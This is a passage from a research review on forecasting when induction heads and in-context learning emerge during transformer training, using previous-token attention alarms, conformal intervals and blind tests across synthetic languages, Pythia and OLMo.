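The training text came from Howe's synthetic language, in which the distance between the two copies of a repeated passage varies. If that distance were fixed, a network could predict the second copy without an induction circuit by always looking back the same number of positions. A trial run showed that Howe's first design allowed this shortcut.

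The thresholds were the same as for the public checkpoints. A previous-token score of 0.10 in any first-layer head triggered the alarm, and a copy advantage of 2 nats at two evaluations in a row counted as onset.

Onset came between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarm went off before onset in all 30 runs, by a median of 975 steps (range 825 to 1,125). The rank correlation between alarm and onset was 0.977 (95% confidence interval 0.911 to 0.995). A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the runs reached onset in the same order that their alarms went off. At 0.977, a run's positions in the two orders typically differ by about two places.

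The time from alarm to onset varied by at most 300 steps between runs, while the onset itself varied by up to 1,750, so most of the difference between early and late runs arose before the alarm. The forecast works because onset follows the alarm after about the same number of steps in every run, but it doesn't help during roughly the first 4,500 steps.

### The same ranking with almost no warning

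A simple rule based on the training loss ranked the runs just as well; its rank correlation with onset was also 0.977. Howe tried many loss thresholds on runs whose onsets were already known and kept the best one, 2.077 nats. Even so, the rule's median lead was only 50 steps, and in the worst case it triggered 25 steps after onset. The loss was falling because the network had begun to copy, so the rule detected a change that had already started.

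Howe had planned to compare the two rules by rank correlation alone. By that measure, the previous-token alarm did not beat the loss, and the paper reports this as a failed prediction. The rules do differ in lead time. A lead of 975 steps is about 15% of the time to onset, while 50 steps is less than 1%.

Early copying did not help forecast onset either. The copy advantage rises slightly before its sharp increase, but the timing of this early improvement had a rank correlation of −0.03 with onset. In these runs, someone who tested only the model's outputs could have seen copying begin without being able to tell when it would improve sharply.

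### From an alarm to an interval

A forecast also needs a margin of error. Howe used split-conformal prediction, which sets the margin from the errors of earlier forecasts:

1. Set aside some of the runs for calibration. Howe used 15 of the 30.
2. For each of these, forecast onset at 975 steps after the alarm and record the size of the error.
3. Choose a margin large enough to cover the required share of errors. For 90% coverage with 15 runs, the standard formula picks the largest error.
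4. Add that margin on both sides of every new forecast.

The method assumes only that a new run comes from the same source as the calibration runs, and errors need not follow a bell curve. Under that assumption, the new run's error is equally likely to have any rank among the 16 errors, so it exceeds the other 15 about one time in 16.

The margin was 150 steps, so an alarm at step 5,500 gave a forecast onset between steps 6,325 and 6,625. These 300-step intervals contained the onset in all 15 remaining runs. Without the alarm, an interval would have to be 1,750 steps wide to cover all 30 onsets, so the alarm made the forecast about six times as precise.

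Fifteen successes out of 15 is still limited evidence. A method that covered only 82% of runs would get a perfect score about one time in 20. Howe had also seen the results of these runs already, so the later tests on new models matter more.

Intervals based on the loss threshold also covered the onsets, but they were available only 50 steps beforehand. Good coverage shows that a forecaster's stated uncertainty is accurate, but it doesn't show how early the forecast comes.

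### Three blind tests

For each blind test, Howe recorded the rule in a public code repository before training the new models.

| What changed | Rule | Onsets inside the interval | Rank correlation | Median lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model width from 256 to 320, repetition density from 0.75 to 0.6 | 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm | 10 of 10 | 0.988 | 1,012 steps |
| Token probabilities of the language | 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm | 9 of 10 | 0.952 | 988 steps |
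| Learning rate | 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step | 5 of 5 | Not reported | Not reported |

No blocked run in these tests set off the alarm. Howe had expected the fixed lead to be the weak point. In the grokking experiments, thresholds fitted to modular arithmetic had failed on handwritten digits, and vice versa.

The same generator produced the new language from a different seed, so the text kept the same structure, although different tokens were likely to follow each one. The repository's public history shows that each rule was set before it was tested, though no outside organization held the records.

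### Why the fixed lead broke

To find out what sets the length of the lead, Howe next trained models with the learning rate or the batch size halved or doubled. If the lead depended on the amount of text processed, halving the batch size would double the number of steps in the lead, and changing the learning rate would have no effect. If it depended on how far the optimizer had moved the weights, the lead should change with the learning rate but not with the batch size.

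Halving the learning rate lengthened the lead from 975 steps to roughly 2,200 (2.27 times as long), and halving the batch size lengthened it to roughly 2,300 (2.35 times as long). In either case, a forecast from the fixed rule would have been more than 1,000 steps too early.

The ratio of the two dates was much more stable. Howe pooled 80 runs: the original 30, the 20 from the first two blind tests, 20 with altered learning rates or batch sizes, and 10 from a harder language that needed a different alarm. Onset times in this pool varied threefold. The median alarm came at 0.843 of the time to onset, half of the alarms came between 0.825 and 0.865, and all of them came between 0.739 and 0.898. Turning the median around gives

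$$t_{\text{onset}} \approx \frac{t_{\text{alarm}}}{0.843} \approx 1.19\,t_{\text{alarm}}.$$

Howe set the interval at 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step, which spans almost exactly the full range of the 80 runs. If the alarm goes off at step 4,000, the central forecast is 1.19 × 4,000 = 4,760, and the interval runs from 4,440 to 5,440. The fixed lead would give an interval of 4,825 to 5,125.

| Alarm | Central forecast, proportional rule | Interval, proportional rule | Interval, fixed lead |
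|---|---|---|---|
| Step 4,000 | 4,760 | 4,440–5,440 | 4,825–5,125 |
| Step 5,500 | 6,545 | 6,105–7,480 | 6,325–6,625 |
| Step 10,000 | 11,900 | 11,100–13,600 | 10,825–11,125 |

The two rules give the same central forecast when the alarm comes at about step 5,130. In the original runs the alarm usually came only a few hundred steps later, and the first two blind tests barely changed the pace of training, so those tests could not have shown which rule was right.

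The proportional rule applies more widely but is much less precise. For an alarm at step 5,500, its interval is 1,375 steps wide. Someone who had already trained the 30 original runs could cover all of them with a 1,750-step interval and no alarm. The fixed lead is far better for familiar settings, but the proportional rule is useful when the settings are new and nobody knows how fast the run will go.

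Howe found the ratio after seeing the 80 runs, so its first real test was the blind one at a new learning rate. The five onsets came at 1.160 to 1.226 times the alarm step, spanning only about a quarter of the permitted range. This is encouraging, but even a rule that was right for 55% of runs would pass a five-run test about once in 20 attempts.

### Where a constant ratio could come from

The two-weight model of a plateau suggests why the ratio should survive a change in learning rate. Suppose a weight starts at 0.001 and grows exponentially, the alarm goes off when it reaches 0.2, and onset comes when it reaches 0.54. (The alarm level is picked to give a ratio of 1.19.)

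| Change | Alarm | Onset | Lead | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3 | 6.3 | 1.0 | 1.19 |
| Learning rate halved | 10.6 | 12.6 | 2.0 | 1.19 |
| Starting weight ten times smaller | 7.6 | 8.6 | 1.0 | 1.13 |

A lower learning rate slows everything equally, so the ratio stays the same. A smaller starting weight delays the alarm and the onset by the same amount, so the lead stays the same. By this reasoning, a fixed lead should work better across seeds and a proportional one across learning rates. Measuring the lead for each configuration would then work better than using one ratio everywhere, and Howe advises developers to measure their own lead.

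It also means that the third blind test used the kind of change that is easiest to predict with a proportional rule. The batch-size runs are more surprising, because a smaller batch makes the gradient noisier without changing its average. If the usual ratio held in those runs, onset came more than twice as late with half the batch size. The equation for GPT-2-style models implies a delay of 29%, and nobody has explained the difference.

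No one has derived the value of the ratio either. In the solvable model of Muşat and colleagues, with 32 pairs in the prompt, it is only about 1.03. Howe suggests that competition between the patterns a network could learn may determine the ratio. In early versions of the harder language, other learnable patterns delayed copying, and the lead grew in proportion. Howe has not tested this hypothesis directly.

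### A similar ratio in Pythia and OLMo

*The Kinetics of Training* (Dong, 2026) reports a very similar rule for public language models. It dates previous-token heads and induction heads to the point in training when the best score for each type reaches 0.5. In five Pythia models, the induction date was 1.241 times the previous-token date. Dong fixed that ratio and used it to forecast the induction date in six other Pythia models. All six forecasts were within 25% of the measured date, with a median error of 5%. The ratio in OLMo-1B was 1.244.

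This looks like a replication on real text, but it is much weaker than that. Pythia has no public checkpoint between steps 512 and 1,000, and both scores typically pass 0.5 in that gap. Dong therefore estimates the dates by interpolation. The scores that Howe and Li measured are enough to show the effect:

| | Score at step 512 | Score at step 1,000 | Estimated step at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 0.37 | 0.95 | 595 |
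| Prefix-matching | 0.019 | 0.93 | 729 |

The ratio of the two estimates is 1.23, almost the same as Dong's. It comes from four scores at two checkpoints and an assumption about the shape of the curves between them. Any Pythia model with similar scores at these steps would give a similar ratio, whatever happened in between. Five of the six test models also had the same design as the fitted models, and differed mainly in that duplicate documents had been removed from their training text.

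Interpolation also makes the main rule unusable during training, because estimating when the previous-token score reached 0.5 requires the checkpoint at step 1,000, and by then the model can already copy. Dong did test a version that forecasts in advance, using one attention score at step 512, before copying begins. Its median error was 12.8%, and all six forecasts again fell within 25%. The paper's signal did much better than 200 randomly chosen heads, but guessing the same step for every model would be a harder baseline to beat.

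Dong derives the ratio from a theory in which the last parts of a circuit must fall into place together by chance. For a circuit with *K* parts, the predicted ratio is

$$e^{\beta(K-1)},$$

where β is a constant fitted to data. With two parts, any measured ratio corresponds to some value of β, so induction alone can't test the formula. The derivation also assumes that waiting times follow an exponential distribution, in which a tenth of waits are shorter than about a tenth of the average and another tenth are longer than 2.3 times the average. Howe's 30 onsets all fell within 14% of 6,525 steps. Dong's own small-scale experiments found similarly regular timing when the final step was easy, so the exponential assumption probably doesn't hold for induction in models like Howe's.

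Public checkpoints don't settle whether Howe's ratio holds either. In Pythia, the ratio holds only if the previous-token score passed 0.10 after about step 376, but the available checkpoints show only that this happened between about steps 256 and 512. In OLMo-2, the score had already passed 0.10 at 1 billion tokens, so the ratio implies that copying began before 1.36 billion tokens, but Howe's next measurement is at 21 billion.

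### An early signal that gives no date

Grokking provides a useful contrast. Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, measures whether the order of training updates matters. Starting from the same weights, the method applies an update from batch A and then one from batch B, and compares the result with the opposite order:

$$\mathcal D = \frac{\lVert\theta_{AB}-\theta_{BA}\rVert}{\lVert\eta g_A\rVert\,\lVert\eta g_B\rVert}.$$

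Here $\theta_{AB}$ and $\theta_{BA}$ are the two sets of final weights, η is the step size, and $g_A$ and $g_B$ are the gradients. The measure, called the commutator defect, is zero if the order makes no difference. An alarm goes off when it exceeds both 20 and ten times its starting level.

On SCAN, a task of turning commands such as "jump twice" into actions, the alarm came before grokking in all 11 runs that had both. Xu fitted the lead as

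$$\text{lead} = 0.149\;t_{\text{grok}}^{1.18},$$

which explained 99% of the variance. That number makes the signal look far more predictive than it is. The lead is the grokking step minus the alarm step, and most alarms came early, so the lead is nearly the grokking step itself. The formula also needs the grokking step as an input, which is exactly what a forecaster doesn't know. For the slowest run, which grokked at step 115,000, it gives a lead of about 140,000 steps and so puts the alarm before training began.

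Two SCAN runs with the same learning rate both set off the alarm at step 1,500, but one grokked at step 4,000 and the other at step 16,000. Across all 11 runs, grokking came at 1.8 to 38 times the alarm step, compared with 1.11 to 1.36 times in Howe's induction runs. The commutator defect gives a much longer warning than previous-token attention does, but it gives almost no indication of when the change will come.

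### How far the result reaches

The onset varied little between Howe's seeds. The latest came at 1.31 times the earliest, barely above the minimum of 1.3 that Howe had set in advance for a meaningful test. The onset also seems to vary little between seeds on ordinary text. In the six configurations that Aoyama and colleagues trained with three seeds each, the standard deviation of the onset step was about 2% to 16%, although widely spaced checkpoints may have hidden some of the variation.

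Forecasts for single runs would be more valuable for abilities whose timing varies widely, such as the digit-repetition task of Baherwani and colleagues, which some small Pythia models learned late or never. Baherwani and colleagues describe such abilities as emerging randomly, and Dong presents the 1.241 rule as a counterexample. The two claims don't really conflict, because the timing can depend on the seed, and so be unknown before training, but still become predictable from a signal inside the run. Testing this requires many seeds of the same model, which Dong's forecasts don't include.

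Copying is also just one form of in-context learning, and a forecast of its onset would have been a poor guide to when Pythia models learned another. Dong tested whether these models could learn invented labels from examples in the prompt. The models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters could do so from about step 3,900, roughly five times the step at which induction heads formed. The 160-million-parameter model took about 12,400 steps, and the 70-million-parameter model never learned the task.

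Every such forecast assumes that training continues as before. When Dong continued training Pythia models on text mixed with repeated passages, induction appeared after about 470 steps when the passages made up half of the mix, after about 1,400 steps when they made up 30%, and never when they made up 15%. Changing the training text after a forecast could shift the onset substantially or prevent it.

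The largest gap is between two-layer models of a synthetic language and real language models, and narrowing it would take fairly little compute. *PolyPythias* (2025) released 45 additional Pythia training runs with different seeds. Their public checkpoints are too sparse for this purpose, but copying begins within the first 1,000 of 143,000 steps. Researchers could retrain the smaller models for only that first 0.7% and save a checkpoint every ten steps. This would show whether the previous-token alarm ranks seeds correctly on ordinary text, and whether onset still comes at about 1.19 times the alarm step.

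## When does the signal appear without in-context learning, or in-context learning without the signal?

Networks can develop previous-token attention without ever learning to copy, and can also learn to copy without any head that attends to the previous token. Supplying this attention from the start of training doesn't make in-context learning (ICL) appear immediately. The signal's reliability as a forecast therefore depends on the training text and the architecture. It also depends on the kind of ICL, because few-shot learning can develop even when training suppresses most copying.

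### Blocked runs and the trap language

The previous-token alarm never went off in the ten networks that Howe trained without repeated passages. It also never went off in five one-layer networks, which trained on repeated passages but didn't develop previous-token attention. In this language, a network seems to build a previous-token head only if a later layer can use it.

Howe then designed a second language to make the alarm fail. In this trap language, the token before the current one selects between two sets of probabilities for the next token, so attending one position back improves predictions even when nothing repeats. The alarm went off in all ten blocked runs, between steps 650 and 4,400, as Howe had predicted before training them.

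Neither previous-token attention nor an early rise in copying was reliable alone. Early copying, for example, set off brief false alarms in two of ten runs. A combined alarm fixed this by requiring both signals at the same evaluation.

| Blocked runs | False alarms, previous-token attention alone | False alarms, combined alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Original language, no repetition | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
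| Original language, one layer | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Trap language | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Induction could develop in ten other runs on the trap language. The combined alarm went off a median of 1,900 steps before onset (range 1,525 to 2,100), and the runs reached onset in the same order as their alarms. An early rise in the prefix-matching score also predicted onset without false alarms, but only 550 steps ahead.

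The lead of 1,900 steps is about twice as long as in the original language, mostly because these runs took longer to reach onset. As a share of the time to onset, the lead was no longer than before. These runs belong to the pool of 80 in which the alarm came at 74% to 90% of the time to onset, so a run with a lead of 1,900 steps must have reached onset between about step 7,300 and step 18,600.

The combined alarm may work because each signal is informative where the other is unreliable. In the trap language, previous-token attention can appear early for the wrong reason, so the alarm has to rely on the rise in copying for its timing. In the original language, the timing of early copying was unrelated to onset, so the alarm relied on previous-token attention instead. However, the combined alarm can't go off before the first sign of the ability itself.

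The combined alarm did not go off in any of the 33 blocked runs across both languages. With 95% confidence, this rules out a false-alarm rate above about 9%. It would take 59 blocked runs without a false alarm to show that the rate is below Howe's cap of 5%.

### Which language does ordinary text resemble?

Ordinary text probably resembles the trap language. Tokenizers split many words into pieces, and a network has to rejoin them to predict what follows. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) identifies this as a reason, unrelated to copying, for previous-token heads to develop.

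They also approximated a blocked run on ordinary text by training a 1-billion-parameter model with Pythia's settings but ignoring the loss on any token that completed a pair already seen in the passage. If "New York" occurred twice, the second "York" didn't count. This rule, which they call Hapax, removed 31.7% of the tokens from the loss. At step 5,000, the model copied random sequences with 13.3% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for an ordinary model. When they instead ignored the same number of randomly chosen tokens, accuracy was 93.5%, so the drop in copying accuracy came from which tokens they ignored.

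The block was only partial. The model still predicted the right token 13% of the time from tens of thousands of candidates, which is far above chance, and one head still reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8. Şahin and colleagues suggest that later heads used previous-token information that the network had developed for other purposes.

The Hapax rule suggests another explanation. When a token has occurred before, only new continuations count toward the loss. Finding the old continuation is still useful, because the network can then rule it out. In the Hapax model, six of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores lowered the probability of the repeated token, compared with two of ten in the ordinary model. Hapax therefore doesn't show how much previous-token attention would develop if finding matches were useless.

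A better test may need no new training. Aoyama and colleagues' models never formed induction heads when only 30% of the training passages contained a repeated pair. Measuring the previous-token score in those models would show whether the signal appears on ordinary text without induction.

### Supplying previous-token attention from the start

If a lack of previous-token attention were all that delayed ICL, a network with that attention from the first training step should learn ICL quickly. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) tested this in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* by clamping, or fixing part of a network's activity throughout training while the rest learns. Their two-layer transformers saw two handwritten characters, each with a random label, and then a third character from the same class as one of the first two. The networks first learned to guess between the two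 labels, which gave 50% accuracy. Later the loss dropped sharply and accuracy rose to 99.99%.

| Part fixed in its finished form | What the loss did |
|---|---|
| None | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 steps |
| Previous-token attention | Much the same |
| Previous-token attention and what the head writes | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 75,000 steps |
| Copying the label to the output | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 steps |
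| Everything needed to find the match | Smooth fall with no plateau |

Perfect previous-token attention would have set off Howe's alarm at step 0, but the plateau and the sharp drop remained. The attention pattern only determines which positions the head reads from. The head also has to write that information in a form the second layer can use. Supplying both the attention pattern and the usable output made the drop much shorter.

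Singh and colleagues conclude that the previous-token, matching and copying steps interact to produce the sharp drop. The model learns each step smoothly when the other two are already in place. Adding classes of characters delayed onset by slowing the learning of the matching step, while adding labels slowed the learning of the copying step. A change in the training data can therefore shift onset by affecting parts of the circuit that the previous-token score doesn't measure.

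The result probably understates how much previous-token attention matters in a language model, because these prompts contain only five tokens. Before any training, the first label gives about half its attention to the character it labels, and the second label gives about a quarter. A perfect pattern raises these shares only two- to fourfold. A token 1,000 positions into a text starts with about 0.1% of its attention on the token before it, so a perfect pattern raises that share about a thousandfold.

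Transplants into a language model fit this reading. Fittschen and colleagues used training sequences of 2,048 tokens and measured the head start that transplants gave a random model, as a difference in perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts text) after 30 million words. The first layer of an English-trained model gave 14% of the full head start. Adding two previous-token heads raised this to 64%, while adding four induction heads instead raised it to only 39%, about the same as six random heads. The researchers didn't evaluate ICL directly.

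In the reverse test, resetting only the two previous-token heads in the English-trained model left 87% of the head start intact. The network can apparently rebuild these heads quickly when the rest of the circuit is in place. They are essential in the finished circuit, though, since removing both cut one induction head's prefix-matching score from 0.70 to 0.01.

Previous-token attention can also be present from the start without affecting when induction heads form. Fittschen and colleagues trained another model on sequences of brackets, in which every bracket has to close but different types may cross. It developed a previous-token head but no induction heads. When they continued training it on English, it kept the head but formed induction heads no earlier than a model with random weights, possibly because the head attended to the right token but wrote nothing the later layers could use,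 as in the clamping experiment. An alarm based on that head would have gone off at the start of the English training, so it could not have predicted when induction heads would form.

### Induction by other routes

A network needs information about the previous token to perform induction, but it doesn't need a head that attends to the previous token. The clearest example is Olsson and colleagues' "smeared key" experiment, which blended each key with the one before it. In the text "A B ... A", if a head relies mostly on the preceding key, the key at B's position identifies A. The second A's query for A then matches B's position directly, so one head can perform induction that would otherwise take two.

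This is why one-layer models gained ICL after the change. An alarm based on previous-token attention could have never triggered, since no head had to attend one position back. The mixing weight would be the natural thing to monitor in such an architecture.

Blended keys also made ICL appear earlier in training in deeper models. Clamping the attention pattern alone did not clearly do so in Singh and colleagues' experiments. The two results are compatible because a blended key supplies the previous token's content as well as its location, so it resembles the clamp on both parts of the previous-token step.

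Olsson and colleagues predicted that if induction heads were only one of several major sources of ICL, part of the improvement would come early and the rest at the usual time. They judged that the results fit a leading role for induction, but the change made less difference in larger models, where other mechanisms could also contribute.

Li's constrained training is a different kind of detour. Small two-layer networks read sequences in which each token usually determined the next, by a rule that changed from one sequence to another. They had to find the rule in earlier examples. Li's penalties on patterns in the query and key weights delayed the circuit by different amounts:

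| Position encoding | Penalized pattern | Time to form, relative to no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Learned position vectors | Asymmetry in the query-key matrix | 2.9 times |
| Rotary | Asymmetry in the query-key matrix | 1.66 times |
| Rotary | Directional part of the rotation | About 1.4 times |

Strong previous-token heads and induction heads formed under every penalty, so these runs are not examples of induction without previous-token attention. The penalties changed only how the weights produced the attention. This is a reason to monitor attention instead of weights, because an alarm based on a particular asymmetry in the weights could have missed these circuits, while the previous-token score should still have risen.

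### Few-shot learning with little copying

In many few-shot tasks, the answer doesn't appear in the prompt. For example, a prompt might pair several countries with their capitals and then name a new country. Şahin and colleagues call such tasks abstractive, and tested their models on 34 of them with five examples per prompt.

| Prompts | Ordinary model | Hapax model |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 20.6% | 19.5% |
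| No example has the same answer as the question | 15.1% | 22.1% |

The second row is the better test because it rules out copying an answer from the examples, which sometimes lets a model succeed on a standard prompt. On this test, the Hapax model did better than the ordinary model, and the two began to learn the tasks at similar points in training. But the Hapax model never had the usual surge in induction. Its one strong prefix-matching head developed gradually over 1,800 steps, whereas 12 of the ordinary model's 128 heads rose suddenly past 0.8.

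The in-context score, which compares the loss on early and late tokens, would have been misleading here because it got worse over training in the Hapax model while few-shot accuracy improved. When Şahin and colleagues computed the score only on tokens that induction can't predict, even the ordinary model showed no sudden rise, so the sharp onset in the usual score mostly reflects copying.

The accuracies are low, and the main comparison uses one seed, although two further runs and a larger pair of 2.8-billion-parameter models showed similar trends. The experiment shows that few-shot learning can develop without the surge, but not that it could develop without any induction, because the Hapax model kept some ability to copy.

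### Heads that carry the task

Much of the few-shot ability in ordinary models comes from function-vector heads. A function vector is a compact internal representation of a task, such as naming a country's capital. Adding it to a network's activity can make the network perform the task without useful examples. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* scores each head in three steps:

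1. Average the head's output over many prompts for one task.
2. Shuffle the answers in new prompts, so the examples no longer show the task.
3. Replace the head's output with the average, and measure how much more strongly the network favors the right answer.

Across 12 models, removing the heads with the highest function-vector scores reduced few-shot accuracy the most. Removing induction heads seemed to matter too, but some of them were also function-vector heads. In models with over 1 billion parameters, removing only the induction heads that weren't also function-vector heads did little more damage than removing random heads. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, the two kinds of head mattered about equally. The in-context score, however, depended more on induction heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, though the difference shrank as models grew.

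Induction heads also develop earlier than function-vector heads. In Pythia, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000, though these figures are approximate because each model had eight checkpoints. Many function-vector heads started with high induction scores, which fell as their function-vector scores rose, but no head changed in the opposite direction.

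The researchers speculate that networks use induction as a stepping stone to the more complex mechanism. They also consider that these heads may do several jobs at once and only appear to switch. To test the first idea, they proposed suppressing induction during training and checking whether function-vector heads still develop. In Hapax, which comes close to that test, function-vector heads still formed and mattered for abstractive tasks, so strong copying is not a necessary step. Some prefix matching survived, however, so a weaker form of induction could still have helped.

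### Recall abilities with separate onsets

A single recall task can require abilities that appear at different times in training. In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on interleaved series of points. Within each series, a single hidden rotation or reflection maps each point to the next. Labels mark where a series starts, stops and resumes, and their meanings change with every prompt.

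To predict the first point after an interruption, the network has to use the label to identify which series has resumed. From the second point on, it can also identify the series from the previous point.

| Ability | When it appeared |
|---|---|
| Predicting the first series in the prompt | Gradually, with no sharp onset |
| Starting afresh on a new series | About 2 million training examples |
| Continuing a resumed series from its second point | Well before recall from the label |
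| Recalling a series from its label | About 15 million examples with one earlier series, 25 million with five |

The order is surprising because the label contains everything needed for both predictions. To find out what the network was using, the researchers replaced the label with another series' label from the prompt. Predictions of the first point became much worse, while later predictions hardly changed. The researchers also analyzed the network's connections and found separate circuits for the first and second points.

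Daniels and colleagues saw a similar gap in public OLMo checkpoints on a translation task, where models could continue an answer before they could reliably start one. A test that requires the whole answer would record only when models could reliably start it. They didn't track induction heads, so we can't tell whether an induction signal would have predicted when either ability appeared.

### Using an induction signal to forecast few-shot ability

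No fixed multiple of the time induction heads take to emerge can forecast when models of different sizes will gain few-shot ability. Induction heads emerged at about the same time in every Pythia size the function-vector study tracked. But the 160-million-parameter model took about three times as long as larger ones to learn Dong's invented labels, and the 70-million-parameter model never learned them.

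In the smallest model, the induction signal would have falsely predicted that the model would learn invented labels. Its function-vector scores were also very low, perhaps because it was too small to develop the mechanism. Howe found that the model later lost much of its induction, with its strongest prefix-matching score falling from 0.93 to 0.36 by 67 billion tokens, so even a correct forecast of onset doesn't show whether the ability will last.

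Hapax shows the opposite error, since anyone waiting for a surge in induction would have missed the start of few-shot learning in that model. Few-shot learning began at a similar time in the ordinary model, which suggests that something other than induction determines when it starts, perhaps how soon a model learns the underlying facts and word meanings. For example, a model can't infer that a prompt calls for capital cities if it hasn't yet learned any.

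Function-vector scores are unlikely to give earlier warning. They measure how strongly a head pushes the network toward the right answer, so they can hardly rise before the network can do the task to some degree. In Pythia, they rose about 15,000 steps after few-shot accuracy began to improve. Heads that later become function-vector heads show induction behavior sooner, but at that stage their induction scores are similar to those of heads that remain ordinary induction heads.
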